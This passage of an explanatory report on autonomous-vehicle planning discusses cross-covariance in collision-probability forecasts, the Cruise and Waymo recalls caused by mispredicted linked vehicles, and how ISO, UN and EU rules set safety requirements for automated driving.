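The vehicle can also check the cross-covariance while driving. Every second, it can compare its forecasts from a few seconds earlier with what happened. If the relative positions of two cars repeatedly differ from their forecasts by more than the pair covariance implies, the planner can stop using the correlation for that pair. A simpler safeguard is to compute the collision probability with and without the cross-covariance and use the higher value. This would give up most of the benefit for following cars, where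 correlation usually lowers the estimate, but keep the higher estimate when correlation raises it, as it can on crossing paths. This safeguard would not help if the predicted mean positions were wrong.

### Two recalls involving bodies that move together

Two recalls in the United States involved vehicles whose parts or loads move together. The first was by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its driverless cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front section, and the bus slowed. The software wrongly estimated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and predicted that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late.

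The software therefore linked the two sections but was wrong about the hidden one's motion. The same kind of mistake can occur with a pair density. Suppose the position of each section has a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the two positions have a correlation of 0.99. If the software places the front 6 metres too far forward, conditioning on that position moves the rear's forecast forward by 5.9 metres and reduces its standard deviation to 0.4 metres. Even though the correlation is correct, the error about the hidden front makes the software nearly certain of a wrong forecast for the visible rear. Inferring the hidden front's motion from the slowing rear would have been valid, and Cruise did not explain why the software failed to do so.

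Cruise had released the faulty software ten weeks before the collision, and the fault affected 300 vehicles. The company installed a correction two days after the collision and reported no other collisions from the same cause.

The second recall concerned Waymo, another robotaxi company. On 11 December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the tow truck as driving straight along a central turning lane while the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. The tow truck did not stop, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured. Waymo updated the software on all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

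Waymo reported that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the towing vehicle. It did not report what motion the software had predicted, or whether the software treated the two vehicles as linked, so the filing gives no basis for saying that a pair covariance would have prevented the collisions. A covariance describes the spread around the predicted positions, so it might not have helped if those positions were wrong. A network trained on ordinary traffic would also have had few examples of trucks travelling backwards.

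The two collisions also show why counting trials can mislead. They involved two Waymo cars in separate encounters, but both resulted from the same software fault and the same unusual combination of vehicles. Waymo considered such encounters exceptionally rare, so a random sample of driving was unlikely to reveal the fault. But once that combination was on the road, every Waymo car that came up behind it was at risk.

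### What standards and regulations require

Industry standards and government rules mostly call for evidence about the vehicle as a whole, and none of those described here sets a maximum collision probability for a planned trajectory. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which includes hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a wrong forecast from software working as designed. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger such hazards and to set criteria for accepting the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including the quality of training data and the evidence that a model is safe in use. UL 4600 lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address but does not set an acceptable level of risk.

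A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. For a model that predicts pair covariances, it would have to cover where the training data came from, in which kinds of traffic engineers tested the predicted correlations, and what the planner does when they are wrong.

#### The UN rules

The new United Nations rules also rely on safety cases. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They come in two texts because only some countries approve vehicles before sale. The text for countries that do, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force in December 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The other text is a global technical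 regulation. Each participating country is expected to start its own process for bringing it into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* highlights the benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed change to the accompanying guidance that would clarify that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this benchmark.

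Manufacturers must support their safety case with simulation, track tests and road driving, and authorities check whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). An amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). For a planner that uses pair covariances, one limitation would be how realistically the simulated drivers react to each other. The working group on these rules meets again in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists SOTIF, the careful-driver benchmark and end-to-end systems on its agenda.

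#### The EU rules

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers of fully automated vehicles choose the criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. A footnote gives $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative value and allows other measures. Demonstrating that rate from driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a fatality, or five and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles each driving ten hours a day.

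A planner's limit on collision probability applies to each trajectory, so it can't be compared directly with a criterion for fatalities per hour. An hour contains 720 five-second trajectories. If one collision in 1,000 were fatal, a rate of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour would allow a collision probability of about $1.4\times10^{-7}$ per trajectory. A planner's limit of 1 per cent is about 70,000 times as high, so staying below it is no evidence that the vehicle meets the criterion.

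For specific situations, the EU rules use times and distances instead of probabilities. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed $v_{\text{rel}}$, is above

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta_b}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

For a vehicle with seated and belted passengers, the braking rate $\beta_b$ is 6 metres per second squared, the delay $\rho$ before braking is 0.1 seconds, and the time $\tau$ to reach full braking is 0.3 seconds. If the ego vehicle is driving at 9 metres per second and a car cuts in at 3 metres per second, the threshold is 0.75 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. A good forecast could help the ego vehicle brake earlier, but a low predicted collision probability would not remove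 the requirement to avoid the collision.

The vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. A strong predicted correlation with the car ahead therefore can't justify following too closely. Manufacturers may depart from the listed parameters if they document their own measures and assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in use. A manufacturer could try to justify relying on predicted correlations this way.

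Some of the requirements affect how a planner weighs severity. Under European Commission rules, a vehicle must not give the lives of people outside it lower priority than those of its occupants, and its strategy should take road users' vulnerability into account. These rules would be hard to reconcile with the egoistic cost that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested, which counts only the ego vehicle's risk, or with a planner that treats hitting a cyclist and hitting a car as equally bad.

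The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left the criterion for acceptable risk unchanged. Special exemptions previously allowed up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The amendment makes unlimited registrations possible for cars with automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. These cars may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing the tests.
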